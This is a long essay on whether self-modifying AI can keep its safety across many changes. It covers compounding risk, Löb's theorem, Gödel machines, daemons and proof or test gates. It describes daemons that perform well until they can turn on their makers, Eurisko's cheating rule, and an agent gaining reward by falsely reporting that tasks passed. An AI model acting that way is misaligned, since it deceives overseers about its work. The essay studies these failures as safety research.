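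It is hard to know how Eurisko would have done on its own, because during the work on the war game Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time and removed rules he considered invalid or undesirable. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory.

Shah could fairly answer that Eurisko was nothing like the general reasoner he had in mind. It understood only fragments of itself, and its changes worked best where it understood most, which is roughly what his view predicts. Even so, the cheating rule suggests that such a reasoner would need to understand more than how its code works. Eurisko could have known Lisp well and still missed the rule. To catch it, Eurisko would also have had to check whether its worth numbers still measured anything useful, and nothing in those numbers indicated that a check was needed.

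### When every change looks worthwhile

The commenter also described a failure that doesn't require a mistake about values. A system can't foresee everything its changes will do, so it accepts each one that seems worth the risk. The commenter thought this could lead to disaster even if every decision looked reasonable by itself.

Suppose a system is worth 100 to its owner, and each available change adds 2 but has a 1 percent chance of destroying the system. The first change has an expected gain of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100, or 0.98, so the system accepts it. If it uses these same figures every time, it will accept every change. It has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 changes. If it survives, it will be worth 700, so the expected value of accepting all 300 is about 34, roughly a third of the original value.

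The system mistakenly keeps counting the possible loss as 100 while it becomes more valuable. A system that updated this figure would stop after 49 changes, when it would be worth 198 and another change would bring no expected gain. This policy has an expected value of about 121, which is better than changing nothing, but there is a 39 percent chance that the system destroys itself along the way. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what else its owner would lose if the system were destroyed.

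If each change is safe with probability *p*, and the risks are independent, the probability that *n* changes are all safe is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If each change is 99 percent safe, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 90 percent over ten changes and 37 percent over a hundred. To be 99 percent sure of getting through a hundred changes, the system would need each one to be about 99.99 percent safe. It couldn't establish such a low failure rate from a few dozen accident-free changes alone.

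But this calculation should count only failures that nobody can undo. If the system or its owners catch and reverse nine bad changes in ten, a 1 percent failure rate becomes a 0.1 percent rate of lasting harm, and the chance of making a hundred changes without lasting harm is 90 percent. If Shah is right to expect that systems will notice and undo most of their mistakes, the risk is much lower.

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano says it is misleading to talk about billions of changes, and thinks that even in the most extreme case people should perhaps talk about tens. He calculates that ten improvements of 30 percent each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient (1.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 13.8). An AI that had improved this much at designing AI would have made the earlier design work obsolete. Developers could also save up small changes and release them together once they add up to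 a 30 percent gain, which he estimates would slow progress by less than a quarter. He doesn't count the changes made before AI does most of the design work, because he thinks bugs at that stage are not catastrophic.

Making fewer changes lowers the total risk, but not by enough on its own. Thirty changes that are each 99 percent safe leave a 26 percent chance of disaster. Christiano's argument also requires each change to be considerably safer than that. He expects this partly because few bugs would both escape detection and alter what the system is trying to do.

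He also argues that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. A software update may contain hundreds of small features without being hundreds of times as likely to fail as a single one. In the extreme case, where a hundred changes all depend on one assumption that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are safe is 99 percent, rather than the 37 percent it would be if each carried a separate 1 percent risk. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the risks of a hundred small edits as independent. But the shared assumption might be that the system's way of checking changes is sound. If that is wrong, more checks of the same kind won't reveal it, and the system may keep approving bad changes with great confidence.

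The risk per change could also fall over time, since a more capable system might be better at checking its work. If the first change carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the system could keep changing itself forever with about a 98 percent chance of never failing. But later changes might become harder to understand faster than the system's understanding improves. Another participant in the 2018 exchange worried about "sufficiently complex" changes for a similar reason, but nobody offered evidence about which effect would be stronger.

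### Why Zhu wanted more than care

These calculations all assume that somebody knows how risky a change is. Zhu argued that even extremely careful people often don't. He imagined a plan with 20 components, all of which must work. The planners give each a 99.9 percent chance of success, so they expect the whole plan to work about 98 percent of the time (0.999<sup>20</sup>). But they have overlooked some unusual circumstances, and three of the components really have only an 80 percent chance of working. The plan's true chance of success is

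0.999<sup>17</sup> × 0.80<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.50

Zhu added that with 100 components the chance would be close to zero. If the same proportion were weak (15 in 100), the chance would be about 3 percent.

Thinking longer won't necessarily help, because the planners may keep missing the same things. Zhu pointed out that Intel had strong reasons to make sure its chips did arithmetic correctly, but it relied on human judgment and sold Pentium processors that made errors in division. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, once accepted one paper proving a result and another proving its opposite. Zhu considered a long search that finds no errors different in kind from a proof that a plan will work under plausible assumptions. Intel now uses formal verification, in which engineers use software to help prove that a design has certain properties.

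Zhu wanted a precise standard of sound reasoning that a computer could check, extended from mathematics and software to plans in the real world. He didn't claim that proof brings certainty. The proof-checking software could be faulty, and a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state. A team could prove that its program never runs out of memory and still have built a program that does the wrong thing. Whether an AI could use such proofs to modify itself is a question about designs that require proof.

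He said his example applies only to plans that have to work the first time, and he excluded activities such as running a company, where people try things and correct them as they go. Shah's cautious system is more like the company. If it tests each component and repairs the weak ones, the plan's original 50 percent chance is a poor guide to how it will turn out. Zhu's argument is strongest for changes that can't be tested safely or reversed, and for faults that testing wouldn't reveal.

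One alternative is to train an AI until it reasons well enough to find these faults. Zhu replied that being good at something is different from knowing exactly what makes it correct. Newton was extremely good at mathematics without a formal notion of proof. Zhu also thought people couldn't train an AI to be better than they are at getting novel reasoning right the first time, because they have too few good examples to train it on. This argument is least convincing in mathematics, where proof-checking software can grade an answer that no human has written, and more convincing for judgments about whether a new system will keep its values, where no such checker exists.

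Zhu also did not expect an AI to supply the missing theory easily. He thought turning vague philosophical ideas into a formal theory was about as demanding a task as he could imagine giving an AI. A system able to do it safely might already have to be the kind of system people wanted the theory for.

### Daemons

Zhu worried about bugs partly because a small one could open a security flaw that went unnoticed until a daemon inside the system suddenly exploited it. The AI might worry about this too, but it might take precautions too late.

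Shah thought daemons can arise when people or a training process search for something that performs a task well. They may find a part that performs it well in order to gain influence, and once it has enough, it turns against them. Good performance doesn't reveal the problem, because the daemon survives by performing well.

Shah's main reason for doubting that formal proof would deal with daemons was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can carry out. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The method has strong mathematical guarantees, yet Shah said it was the case in which people were most confident that daemons arise. One of those programs could predict well until a false prediction would serve some purpose of its own. Shah saw no reason to expect Zhu's approach to keep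 daemons out if they can arise even in Solomonoff induction.

Zhu agreed with Shah that daemons needed separate research and that his approach wouldn't be enough by itself. But he was thinking of other daemons, which arise because a real AI is part of the world it reasons about and contains many interacting parts. He compared such an AI to a society whose members play politics. He hoped that a system able to prove things about its own code's correctness and security could leave these daemons almost nothing to exploit.

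Shah said he had no intuition for why daemons of this second kind should exist or how they would take over. He thought the argument came close to assuming that a bad thing exists and then concluding that bad things will happen. The complaint is reasonable because Zhu gave no worked example of such a daemon. But Solomonoff induction shows that a guarantee about how well a method predicts doesn't cover everything inside it. Anybody who hopes to make self-modification safe by proof would therefore have to prove something about daemons as well as performance.

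### How much Zhu thought depended on the theory

Zhu thought it about 85 percent likely that people need to formalise zero-shot reasoning before they can build a recursively self-improving AI that they know to be safe. By "recursively self-improving" he meant that the AI could become enormously more intelligent within a year. He thought it only about 20 percent likely that they need to formalise it before they can build AI capable of a "pivotal act", a forum term for an action that would greatly and lastingly reduce the danger from AI. He also thought it about 70 percent likely that progress on zero-shot reasoning would help with related problems, such as making AI systems accept correction.

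The 85 percent figure is about knowing that a system is safe. A system could turn out to be safe without anyone having been able to know it, so Shah could accept the figure and still expect things to go well. The 20 percent figure suggests that Zhu himself thought the first powerful systems could probably manage without the theory.

Much of their disagreement was therefore about what happens after those first systems. Zhu was considering an AI that might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking, revise its plans millions or billions of times, and still need to be pursuing the right goals a billion years later. He thought even a tiny chance of a critical error at each revision would be too high. Shah advised against building an AI that had to get everything right for a billion years. He saw about zero chance that the first general AI would go through such a rise within hours.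 He also suggested that if a one-in-a-million risk was too high over a billion years, people could spend part of the first 10,000 years working out what to do about it.

Zhu largely accepted this for a world in which people hold off on building the faster kind of AI, but he doubted that they would. Even if countries cooperated on AI in general, he gave only a 50 percent chance that they would also coordinate on rapid self-improvement, rising to about 80 percent if AI developed much more slowly. He thought people would probably not finish the theory in time, but that visible progress on it would make them more willing to wait.

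## Protocols that require proof

Designers who doubt that a system will judge its own changes well can require it to prove that a change is good before making it. The system wouldn't need to sense danger, because it would leave itself unchanged whenever it failed to find a proof. The rule would also provide roughly the assurance Zhu wanted. But researchers who worked through the details found it hard to write a version that lets a system keep improving itself without also letting it fool itself. Shah's remark that a protocol would be either too lax or too strict describes their difficulty fairly well.

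### The Gödel machine

The best-known design, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The program begins with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, and whatever the designers know about its surroundings. The searcher tries pairs of possible rewrites and attempted proofs. It can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so a proof can contain a false step only if an axiom is false. When a proof reaches the required conclusion, the program carries out the rewrite, even if it replaces the proof searcher.

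The required conclusion compares two values of a utility function. In Schmidhuber's typical case, this is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time *t* to the end of its life *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ Σ<sub>τ=*t*..*T*</sub> *r*(τ) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its surroundings, and *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ. The surroundings may behave randomly, following an unknown probability distribution μ. The machine's axioms specify only that μ belongs to some set *M*. The machine must prove that *u* will be higher if it makes the rewrite now than if it leaves its program unchanged.

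The machine compares each rewrite with leaving its program as it is, which includes continuing to search for other rewrites. A rewrite that helps a little now but would hinder a much better one later therefore fails the comparison. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, relative to its axioms, resources and utility function.

Suppose the coding agent were a Gödel machine considering whether to replace a sorting routine with a faster one. It could prove that both routines return the same list for every input and that the new one takes fewer steps. If its axioms assign a value to saved time, it could then prove that the replacement is worthwhile. But if the designers had rewarded it for reporting that tasks passed, it could also prove that it would get more reward by reporting success every time.

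### Why the proofs are hard to find

The proof is easy for the sorting routine because the old and new programs do the same thing. A learning system, however, improves mostly by changing its behavior. To adopt newly trained weights, a Gödel machine would have to prove a theorem about the expected reward from a function with billions of parameters, acting in an environment described only by the machine's axioms.

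The designers also have to choose how broad to make *M*. A broad set will include worlds in which the old weights do better, and the proof has to show that the new ones are better despite those worlds. A narrow set makes the proof easier to find, but the proof then depends on an assumption about the world that may be false. Training avoids this choice by trying the weights on examples and measuring the results, which provides evidence but not a proof.

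The search can be very slow. A 100-symbol proof in a 30-symbol alphabet is one of about 5 × 10<sup>147</sup> possible strings. Schmidhuber's searcher does better than trying them all, because it tests short programs that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof if the proof has a regular pattern. But it is far from clear that a proof about one particular network would have such a pattern.

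Some useful changes have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber doesn't see this as a serious problem, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That would be true if people also insisted on proof, but they routinely adopt new drugs and software because they worked when tried.

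Another difficulty arises when a machine tries to replace the part of itself that finds proofs. It must show that the actions its successor proves to be good will really be good, although it doesn't yet know what those actions are.

### Judging a mind without predicting it

If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, it would hardly need the successor. In the MIRI report *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Their term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict what a greater intelligence would do.

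People already do something similar. A reference entry also titled *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win and do so effectively. An agent judging a successor has to use the same kind of abstract reasoning. Ideally, it would argue that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that what it has proved is true.

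In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to formalise this. They modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which then do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version failed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write □*p* for the statement that *T* proves *p*. It seems harmless for *T* to assert □*p* → *p*, that if it proves *p* then *p* is true. Löb's theorem is that *T* can prove this only for statements *p* that it can already prove:

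□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*

The theorem is surprising because □*p* → *p* looks like a modest claim that should hold whether or not *p* is true. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the conjecture is false. A mathematician might still want to say that the conjecture is true if it is provable. But if *T* proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem *T* would also prove the conjecture, which is false.

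The proof of the theorem uses Gödel's method to write a sentence *q* that is equivalent to □*q* → *p*, or "if this sentence is provable, then *p*". Suppose that *T* proves □*p* → *p*. Then *T* can carry out the following argument. If *q* has a proof, then *T* also proves that *q* has one, and together these yield a proof of *p*. So □*q* implies □*p*, which by the assumption implies *p*. Since *q* is equivalent to □*q* → *p*, *T* has now proved *q*. *T* therefore also proves □*q*, and *p* follows from *q* and □*q*.

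This argument uses only a few properties of proof, such as *T*'s ability to combine proofs and confirm the ones it has. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), standard formal accounts of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle and become inconsistent when an agent can reflect on its own reasoning. The paper offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

A real computer can only search for proofs up to some length. This limit does not by itself remove the difficulty, because Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

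### How the obstacle blocks a successor

Suppose an agent will take an action *b* only if it can prove in *T* that taking *b* leads to a safe outcome *G*. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it wants to prove, for every action *b*, that

□(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*)

To approve its successor in general, the agent would have to prove, for every action, that if the successor proves the action safe, the action is safe. This statement has the form □*p* → *p*, with "*b* → *G*" in place of *p*. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it only for actions that it can already prove safe. If the agent could prove the statement for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including deleting all the backups. A sound theory doesn't prove that, so the agent can't give its successor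 general approval, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose *T*<sub>0</sub> is the weakest theory in which the coding agent can still check its own edits. *T*<sub>1</sub> is *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true. *T*<sub>2</sub> extends *T*<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and *T*<sub>3</sub> extends *T*<sub>2</sub>. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent *T*<sub>3</sub> from including this assumption about *T*<sub>2</sub>, because no theory in the chain includes it about itself.

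An agent that starts with *T*<sub>3</sub> can speed up its test step if the new version uses *T*<sub>2</sub>. That version can repair a memory leak if its successor uses *T*<sub>1</sub>, and the successor can make one final change if the version after it uses *T*<sub>0</sub>. If this last version finds a fault in the new test step, it can't approve the repair, even though the repaired program would reason exactly as well as the current one. By then the protocol is too strict, because it rejects a change that anyone would want.

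The loss of logical strength probably matters little, because the statements that *T*<sub>3</sub> proves and *T*<sub>2</sub> doesn't are mostly of interest to logicians. The bigger problem is that the chain ends, but if Christiano is right that people should talk about tens of changes, designers could start with *T*<sub>100</sub> and never reach the end.

But such an agent also uses up levels when it decides to keep running until tomorrow, because it must rely on what tomorrow's version will prove using the same theory. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum report on a MIRI workshop, notes that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

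A rule that only compares the successor with the present version, like the Gödel machine's, avoids some of this. If two programs choose the same actions, neither is less safe than the other, and the agent can show this without proving that either is safe. This works for the sorting routine, but not for a successor that searches longer for proofs and so takes actions the present version would never have found, which is the kind of change that makes a system more capable.

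### Leaving the task to the next version

The obvious way to loosen the rule, letting an agent trust a successor as strong as itself, can lead the agent and its successors to put off a task forever. Suppose the owner asks the coding agent to check, once, that it can restore a backup. Any version may do it, and there is no deadline. The agent reasons that its successor will have the same instruction and will either check the backup or make sure that a later version does. It concludes that the check will happen whatever it does now, so it gets on with other work. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them checks the backup.

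This is the procrastination paradox, which writers usually describe with a button that some agent must press. Each agent can validly infer from its trust in the next agent that the button will be pressed, but no agent ever presses it. A theory can be free of contradictions and still prove something false, and this happens when, in an endless chain, each agent's theory implies that the next one's can be trusted.

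*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that the problem also arises when probabilities replace proofs. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that agent *i* presses the button and *b<sub>i</sub>* the probability that agent *i* or a later one does. Agent *i* must press if *b*<sub>*i*+1</sub> is less than 1, and may do as it likes otherwise. If some *b<sub>i</sub>* were less than 1, *b*<sub>*i*+1</sub> would be as well, so agent *i* would have to press, which would make *b<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1. So every *b<sub>i</sub>* must be 1. But the rule then places no limit on the *a<sub>i</sub>*, so they can all be 0, and in that case no agent presses the button even though every agent is certain that one will.

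The post uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle answers randomly when a definite answer would create a contradiction. It allows the impossible combination because it only has to make the agents' beliefs agree with each other.

The paradox may not matter outside mathematics. A deadline solves the problem because it makes the chain finite, and the last agent can't pass the task on. Any reward that shrinks with delay also solves it. If checking the backup is worth 1 percent less with each version, checking it now is better than leaving it to the next one. A reader of the post found it hard to take the paradox seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many ways of reasoning fail in them. The best reply there was that a person immediately sees that the only way to get the button pressed is to press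 it. A theory of reasoning that doesn't account for this hasn't captured how people reason, which is a reason to be less confident in what it implies about an AI.

For designers, the paradox is probably most useful as a general warning about loosened rules. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents the two failures as alternatives. In its model, naive approaches either allow an agent to put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. This is Shah's dilemma, but only for the obvious protocols in one formal model. It doesn't show that every protocol must fail in one way or the other.

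### Designs that avoid both failures

Some less obvious protocols avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a construction that workshop participants called Marcello's waterfall, after Herreshoff. Each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of logical strength. The original waterfall avoids the Löbian obstacle but not the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that a modified form, the consistency waterfall, avoids both, and so does another design from the same paper, model polymorphism.

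The workshop report criticizes these designs for solving the two known puzzles without giving an agent ordinary trust in itself. A waterfall agent can trust a slightly altered successor but not an exact copy of itself, so it has to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. An agent built on model polymorphism can trust an exact copy about future decisions but not about the present decision.

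The report proposes further tests to show what is missing. In one, an agent runs short of memory and writes a hard theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and knows it must have proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. In another, an agent facing a difficult decision sees that a copy of itself has already worked through the same decision and acted. It knows the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe, but it still can't save time by taking the same action.

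A reader doubted that an agent should pass this last test, because somebody could tell an agent that it was about to take some action, and the agent would conclude that it must have proved the action safe and go ahead. The report's author responded by adding the condition that the copy must have reached the decision by itself. The exchange shows how a small increase in trust can create a way to misuse that trust.

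Nik Weaver, a mathematician, suggested that an agent could act on "I have proved *p*" as readily as on *p*, without adopting *p* as a belief. This solves the notebook problem, but according to the workshop report it solves neither the copied decision nor the original obstacle. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) also considers letting a second agent think but not act, which turns the problem into one his method can handle. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Lenat had adopted much the same restriction with Eurisko for practical reasons.

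### Probability in place of certainty

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which applies to proof, doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. An agent might then be able to judge that its successor's conclusions are very likely true, even if it can't prove that they always are.

In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász drafted a logic in which a system can hold almost accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If it gives a statement φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that it does:

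*a* < P(φ) < *b* → P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

This approach is now usually called probabilistic reflection. It avoids contradiction by leaving the system slightly unsure of the exact probabilities. But it suffers from a probabilistic form of the procrastination paradox, and no real computer could run it. According to the workshop report, nobody yet knew whether it got past the Löbian obstacle.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is closer to something a computer could run. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which the reasoner will buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory requires that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets on which the reasoner is sure to lose money. A reasoner that hasn't finished its calculations can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker who has already done them could always win.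 Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its future self. Roughly, supposing that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it now gives the statement at least about 90 percent. This is much closer to ordinary self-trust than anything the proof-based designs achieved. But the guarantee is about the long run, so it doesn't determine how good the reasoner's beliefs are on any particular day, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent about to make an irreversible change needs to know whether its current beliefs are good enough. The theorem is also about beliefs, whereas a system that modifies itself must choose actions.

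### Demski's work on trust

Abram Demski, who formerly worked at MIRI, has tried to connect an agent's self-trust with what it wants to do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust relative to a list of possible modifications. One agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to make any of those modifications to the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time.

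They point out that a desirable property will rarely last unless other properties last with it. To keep testing changes on copies, the coding agent must also keep whatever lets it understand the results and whatever makes it care about them. An argument that caution will last therefore has to cover the agent's whole design, at least in outline.

Their agents maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy, a rule for responding to every possible observation, in one step. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the two policies have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to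 modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because nothing in it has to trust anything else. A real agent can't settle every future response in one calculation, but an agent that decides case by case can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button twice and doesn't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability *q*, pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*) and pressing red is worth 5*q*, so it presses red whenever *q* is above two thirds. Such an agent would have a good reason to rewrite itself so that it always pressed green.

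Their main theorem assumes that such problems don't arise, and that the agent knows its later choices will come from the same decision procedure but not what those choices will be. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This gives it a reason to trust a future self it can't predict, a reason that the proof-based agents lacked because of Löb's theorem.

The other assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger a further modification. The agent must also expect at least as much from its best future choice as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call even the improved results they hope for "woefully unrealistic", and they haven't yet worked out how to combine this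 decision theory with logical induction.

They expect that even the most realistic theorems will have to limit self-modification, because the consequences of a permanent change never end, so an agent can't learn from them how good the change is. This counts against Shah's reliance on testing, since trying a change on a copy for a week shows only a week of consequences.

Such a theorem would also show only that an agent has no wish to change. An agent with bad goals could meet the same conditions and be just as stable. Demski and colleagues hope to find other uses for the idea, such as an AI that trusts people enough not to interfere when they modify it. That would help with the conflict between guarding its goals and accepting correction.

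### Trusting a record instead of an axiom

Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling research at a workshop in 2012, came to doubt that it addressed an important safety problem. In his essay on Arbital, he observes that people have no axiom that all their beliefs are true. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgments as it treats those of wise peers, as evidence that may be strong but can be outweighed.

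On this view, the paradoxes are much less of a problem. Take the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50 percent". If an agent notices that it has given this sentence 49 percent, it learns that the sentence is true and raises its estimate. It can do this because it was never committed to keeping its earlier estimate. Christiano concludes that methods for "licensing" successors aren't promising unless they also improve an agent's predictions.

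The Löbian obstacle seems to stop an agent that will act only on proof. People can't prove their own reasoning sound, yet they make plans for next year and rely on notes they wrote last week. If a general reasoner resembles people in this respect, Löb's theorem gives no reason to expect it to get stuck. Even people who use formal proof can't prove their axioms sound from the axioms themselves, and they accept those axioms partly because they have worked.

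The best reply is that a track record covers only the kinds of things an agent has done before. People have a long record of reasoning with human brains, but almost none of redesigning them. Someone who has drunk coffee for years without harm has learned little about a new drug that might remove the wish to stop taking it. Similarly, when a system changes how it reasons, its record comes from the way of reasoning it is about to replace. The record would also have to be very long, since a few dozen changes without an accident can't show that the failure rate is low enough to make a long series of changes safe.

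Neither side has a full account of how much trust a track record justifies. Christiano says it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it has learned. He thinks this calls for different methods from the ones MIRI was using. Logical induction gives a partial account, since its reasoner comes to trust its future self by avoiding losing bets rather than by adopting an axiom.

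### Gates that check a narrower claim

Proof is easier to use when it doesn't have to show that a successor will be good in general. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems in which every change to the program must pass through a gate. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate is ideally a small, trusted program that only checks the evidence. Amin thinks this has become practical because proof checkers now work on large programs and language models can write both the changes and the proofs.

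She sorts gates partly by the evidence they examine, such as a record of a sandbox run, a check that each operation receives the right kind of data, or a complete formal proof. Gates also differ in the rule they apply to each change and in what the accepted changes guarantee together. Suppose the coding agent proposes to report success whenever its tests take too long. A check on kinds of data would accept this, because a false report of success is the same kind of data as a true one. A gate that required proof that every reported success follows a completed test would reject it, but only if somebody had thought to write that requirement.

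In Amin's worked example, the program is an interpreter, which carries out instructions written in a programming language, and the language lets users change how the interpreter works. The gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It accepts a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4), which previously had no use, gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

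This gate allows real changes and keeps its guarantee, so a proof-based protocol doesn't have to stop self-modification altogether. But its rule would block some good changes and allow some harmful ones. If the interpreter had always given a wrong answer to some calculation, correcting it would change an existing result, so the gate would block the correction. The gate would also allow a harmful new instruction, as long as the old instructions still worked. A designer could choose a different rule, but would have to state it precisely enough to prove things about it, and nobody knows how to do that for "keeps the owner's values".

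Amin also asks whether the system can modify the gate. Some systems have a single fixed gate, but her example has a tower of levels. Each gate's rule is stored one level up, and the system can change that rule only by passing the gate there. Eurisko, which she cites as an early case of self-modification that nobody could govern, at first had no such separation between levels.

The tower avoids the Löbian obstacle rather than overcoming it, because no gate has to approve its own replacement and the small proof checker stays trusted throughout. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 post about his research plans, suggested a similar compromise for AI. Designers would fix the top level of the learning algorithm and let everything below it become very powerful, which might make it easier to show that the system keeps some desirable properties. The commenter still thought work on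 the obstacle mattered for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, since such a system might eventually need to change the part its designers had fixed.

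## Protocols that accept changes on test results

Designers who want an external rule but can't get a proof can accept or reject changes based on test results. Such a rule will sometimes be wrong, so they have to choose how often it may accept a bad change and how often it may reject a good one.

Shah's complaint that a protocol is either too lax or too strict then becomes a claim about two error rates, the rate of false acceptances and the rate of missed improvements. With a fixed number of test tasks, lowering one rate raises the other. More tasks can lower both, so the dilemma depends partly on how many tasks it is practical to run.

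### The cost of testing a hundred edits

Suppose the coding agent proposes 100 edits to its own program, all of them useless, and its owner uses a test that a useless edit passes 5 percent of the time. On average, five edits will pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 percent. To lower that chance to about 5 percent, the owner could make the test a hundred times stricter, so that a useless edit passes only 0.05 percent of the time.

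A stricter test needs more tasks to recognise a good edit. Suppose one edit raises the share of tasks the agent completes from *p*<sub>0</sub> = 50 percent to *p*<sub>1</sub> = 52 percent, and the owner wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If the old and new versions work on separate random sets of tasks, each version needs about

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² [*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²

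tasks. Here *z*<sub>α</sub> and *z*<sub>β</sub> express the two error rates as numbers of standard deviations. At the 5 percent level they are 1.645 and 0.842, and *n* is about 7,700. At the 0.05 percent level *z*<sub>α</sub> rises to 3.291 and *n* to about 21,300. A test a hundred times stricter therefore needs less than three times as many tasks. But if the owner can't afford them and applies the stricter level to 7,700 tasks, the chance of accepting the good edit falls from 80 percent to about 21 percent.

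Giving both versions the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, because the comparison no longer depends on which version got the easier ones. If the versions get different results on only 10 percent of tasks, the two figures fall to about 1,500 and 4,300.

### Undoing changes that did not pay

An early protocol of this kind came from Schmidhuber and his colleagues, who worked in the 1990s on programs that could modify their own way of learning. As he explains in *Goedel Machines*, their success-story algorithm tests changes after making them and undoes any that haven't led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

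Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the times of the changes still in force. The algorithm removes the latest changes, one by one, until

*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*<sub>1</sub>)]/(*t* − *v*<sub>1</sub>) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*<sub>2</sub>)]/(*t* − *v*<sub>2</sub>) < …

The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the previous one. Suppose a program earns 1 point an hour for 100 hours, makes a change, earns 2 points an hour for the next 100, makes another change, and earns 1.5 points an hour for 100 more. Its average is 1.5 overall, 1.75 since the first change and 1.5 since the second. The algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first.

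Each check measures reward up to the present, so a change gets credit for later improvements it made possible. Schmidhuber's essay *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* presents this as a basis for "learning how to learn". A change that passes one check by luck can also be removed at a later one if the luck doesn't last.

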